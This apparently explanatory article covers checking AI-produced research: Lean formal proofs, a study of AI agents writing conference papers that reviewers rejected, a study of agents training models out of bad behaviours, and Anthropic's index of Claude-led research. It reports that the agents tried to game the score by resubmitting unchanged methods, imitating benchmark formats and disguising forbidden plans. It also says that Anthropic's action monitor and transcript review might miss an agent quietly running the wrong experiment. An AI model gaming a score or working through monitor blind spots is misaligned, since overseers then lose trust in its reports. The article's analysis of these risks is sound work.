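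A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. For example, the definition might say that a number is even if it equals 2 times a whole number, and the statement might be that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof then takes two even numbers, 2m and 2n, and shows their sum is 2(m + n), which fits the definition. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and results that Lean has already checked. It makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or how convincing it sounds.

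An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof step, and Lean will accept the step for the time being. OpenAI's files contain no such gaps, which Quartz (2026) takes to mean that every step is verified. A careful reader would also list the axioms each proof uses, because an author can add new axioms and Lean accepts them without proof.

Repeated attempts do little harm when the checker is this strict. An agent could submit a thousand faulty proofs of the same statement, and Lean should reject them all unless its kernel has a bug. OpenAI says it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten solutions, but Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. That number matters for judging the model's capability, but it doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true.

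However, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. You can therefore prove in Lean that a number other than 5 gives 0 when you subtract 5 from it. The proof is correct under Lean's definition, but the result would surprise anyone who read the minus sign in the usual way.

A mistake in a theorem's conditions can make the theorem trivially true. Suppose someone wants to prove that every odd prime greater than 2 has a certain property, but types "even" instead of "odd". There are no even primes greater than 2, so Lean will accept a proof that they all have the property, whatever it is.

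Someone who knows the field therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, and OpenAI's manuscript is 249 pages long. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* similarly says that experts still have to validate the formal version and its translation from the ordinary proof. The need is greater if a model writes both the statement and the proof, because after many tries it might succeed only by proving a version of the statement that is easier than the real problem.

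OpenAI says that its staff helped formalise the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. Having an outside mathematician compare the ten formal statements with the original problems would add more assurance than running Lean again. Lean checks only the formal proof, so the English argument in the manuscript could contain a gap that the Lean version doesn't. People in the field have to judge whether a result is new or important.

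### Research that only experts could judge

For much research, nobody can write a formal statement of success in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer matches what the model was built to handle.

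Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had worked on the same questions for months, and the agents could not look up their answers. These researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran experiments that took hundreds of hours of computing. The researchers stepped in to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

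Both reviewers rejected the work, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected most to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions the evidence did not support. In the study of changed data, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no useful signal of this kind existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the study of personas, David Africa objected that the agent appeared to have hand-picked its five main traits, and that one of its measures might be circular. Both reviewers also found the papers hard to follow and saw little new in them.

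Models had already raised many of these objections. Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished document and the NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance, and its last review of the study of changed data made essentially the same point as Nguyen. But it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and it usually gave a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the papers needed better experiments. They also gave too much weight to another AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

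Both papers deserved rejection, so these results don't establish whether the model reviewer can recognise good research.

The agents had a rough rubric, since they knew that the NeurIPS form covers quality, clarity, significance and originality. But the form doesn't specify what evidence would answer a particular question, and the agents treated small or artificial datasets as enough. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which a very simple program could have checked, and the conference would have rejected them for it without a review.

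Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control, which they disclose as a possible bias. Conference reviews are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. But the two AI-written papers scored so low that ordinary disagreement between reviewers probably doesn't explain the result.

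Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the study of changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent used real data, while the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced a paper without a new contribution.

### Research with a numerical target

Opus 4.8 did much better in a study where people had already defined success as a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Chen and colleagues chose the behaviours, selected three to five benchmarks to measure each one, and set the rules, while the agents chose the training methods.

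For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If training raises a model's score on a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 and a perfect score is 1, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while their ordinary average is 0.5. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets a total of zero, so an agent can't score well by improving the model on one benchmark and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

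The agents never saw the test questions, and they did not know about an extra benchmark for each behaviour. On all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark too. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The main experiment's success therefore depended heavily on people choosing several different measures of each behaviour.

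Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods and probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

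The agents sometimes tried to raise their score without improving their method. A model flagged suspected cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The true rate could be higher, since Opus 4.8 may have missed some cheating by agents running on the same model.

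The contrast with the rejected papers doesn't prove that a numerical target made the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents could train a model in about half an hour and learn from the score, so they could try far more ideas. They also had a lower standard to meet, because a method only had to reduce the bad behaviour, whereas Kirgis and colleagues wanted a paper worth publishing. On the problem of models agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% of the agents' methods used the same general approach, which built on published work, so a conference reviewer might have found most of them unoriginal.

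A numerical target also requires someone to have noticed a problem and found a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents' safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents detect. People would then be wrongly confident that they had made a new model safe. Bun's users eventually ran into some of the faults its tests had missed, but an error in safety research might have no visible effect until someone relied on the model in a dangerous situation.

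### Anthropic's index of its own research

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, the second highest, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that none of the work it measured has reached full autonomy.

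Anthropic based the index on its own models' ratings of internal records such as Slack messages. Whether Claude led a task or collaborated on it is a matter of judgment, so lenient ratings could raise the figure without any change in the work. A model might also treat a confident progress report as evidence that Claude had done more than it had. People outside the company could test for this by rating a sample of the same records.

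The index also measures who does the work, not how good it is. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did most of the work on both projects from a general instruction, so they would arguably count as leading them, but both projects ended in rejection. The 26% is compatible with Anthropic's researchers rejecting much of what Claude produces or using nearly all of it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey. Work records avoid some of the weaknesses of surveying people's impressions, but only if the ratings are accurate.

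Mint also reports that people see little of the agents' activity. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person. These systems are meant to detect dangerous behaviour, so they would probably not flag an agent that carefully ran the wrong experiment.
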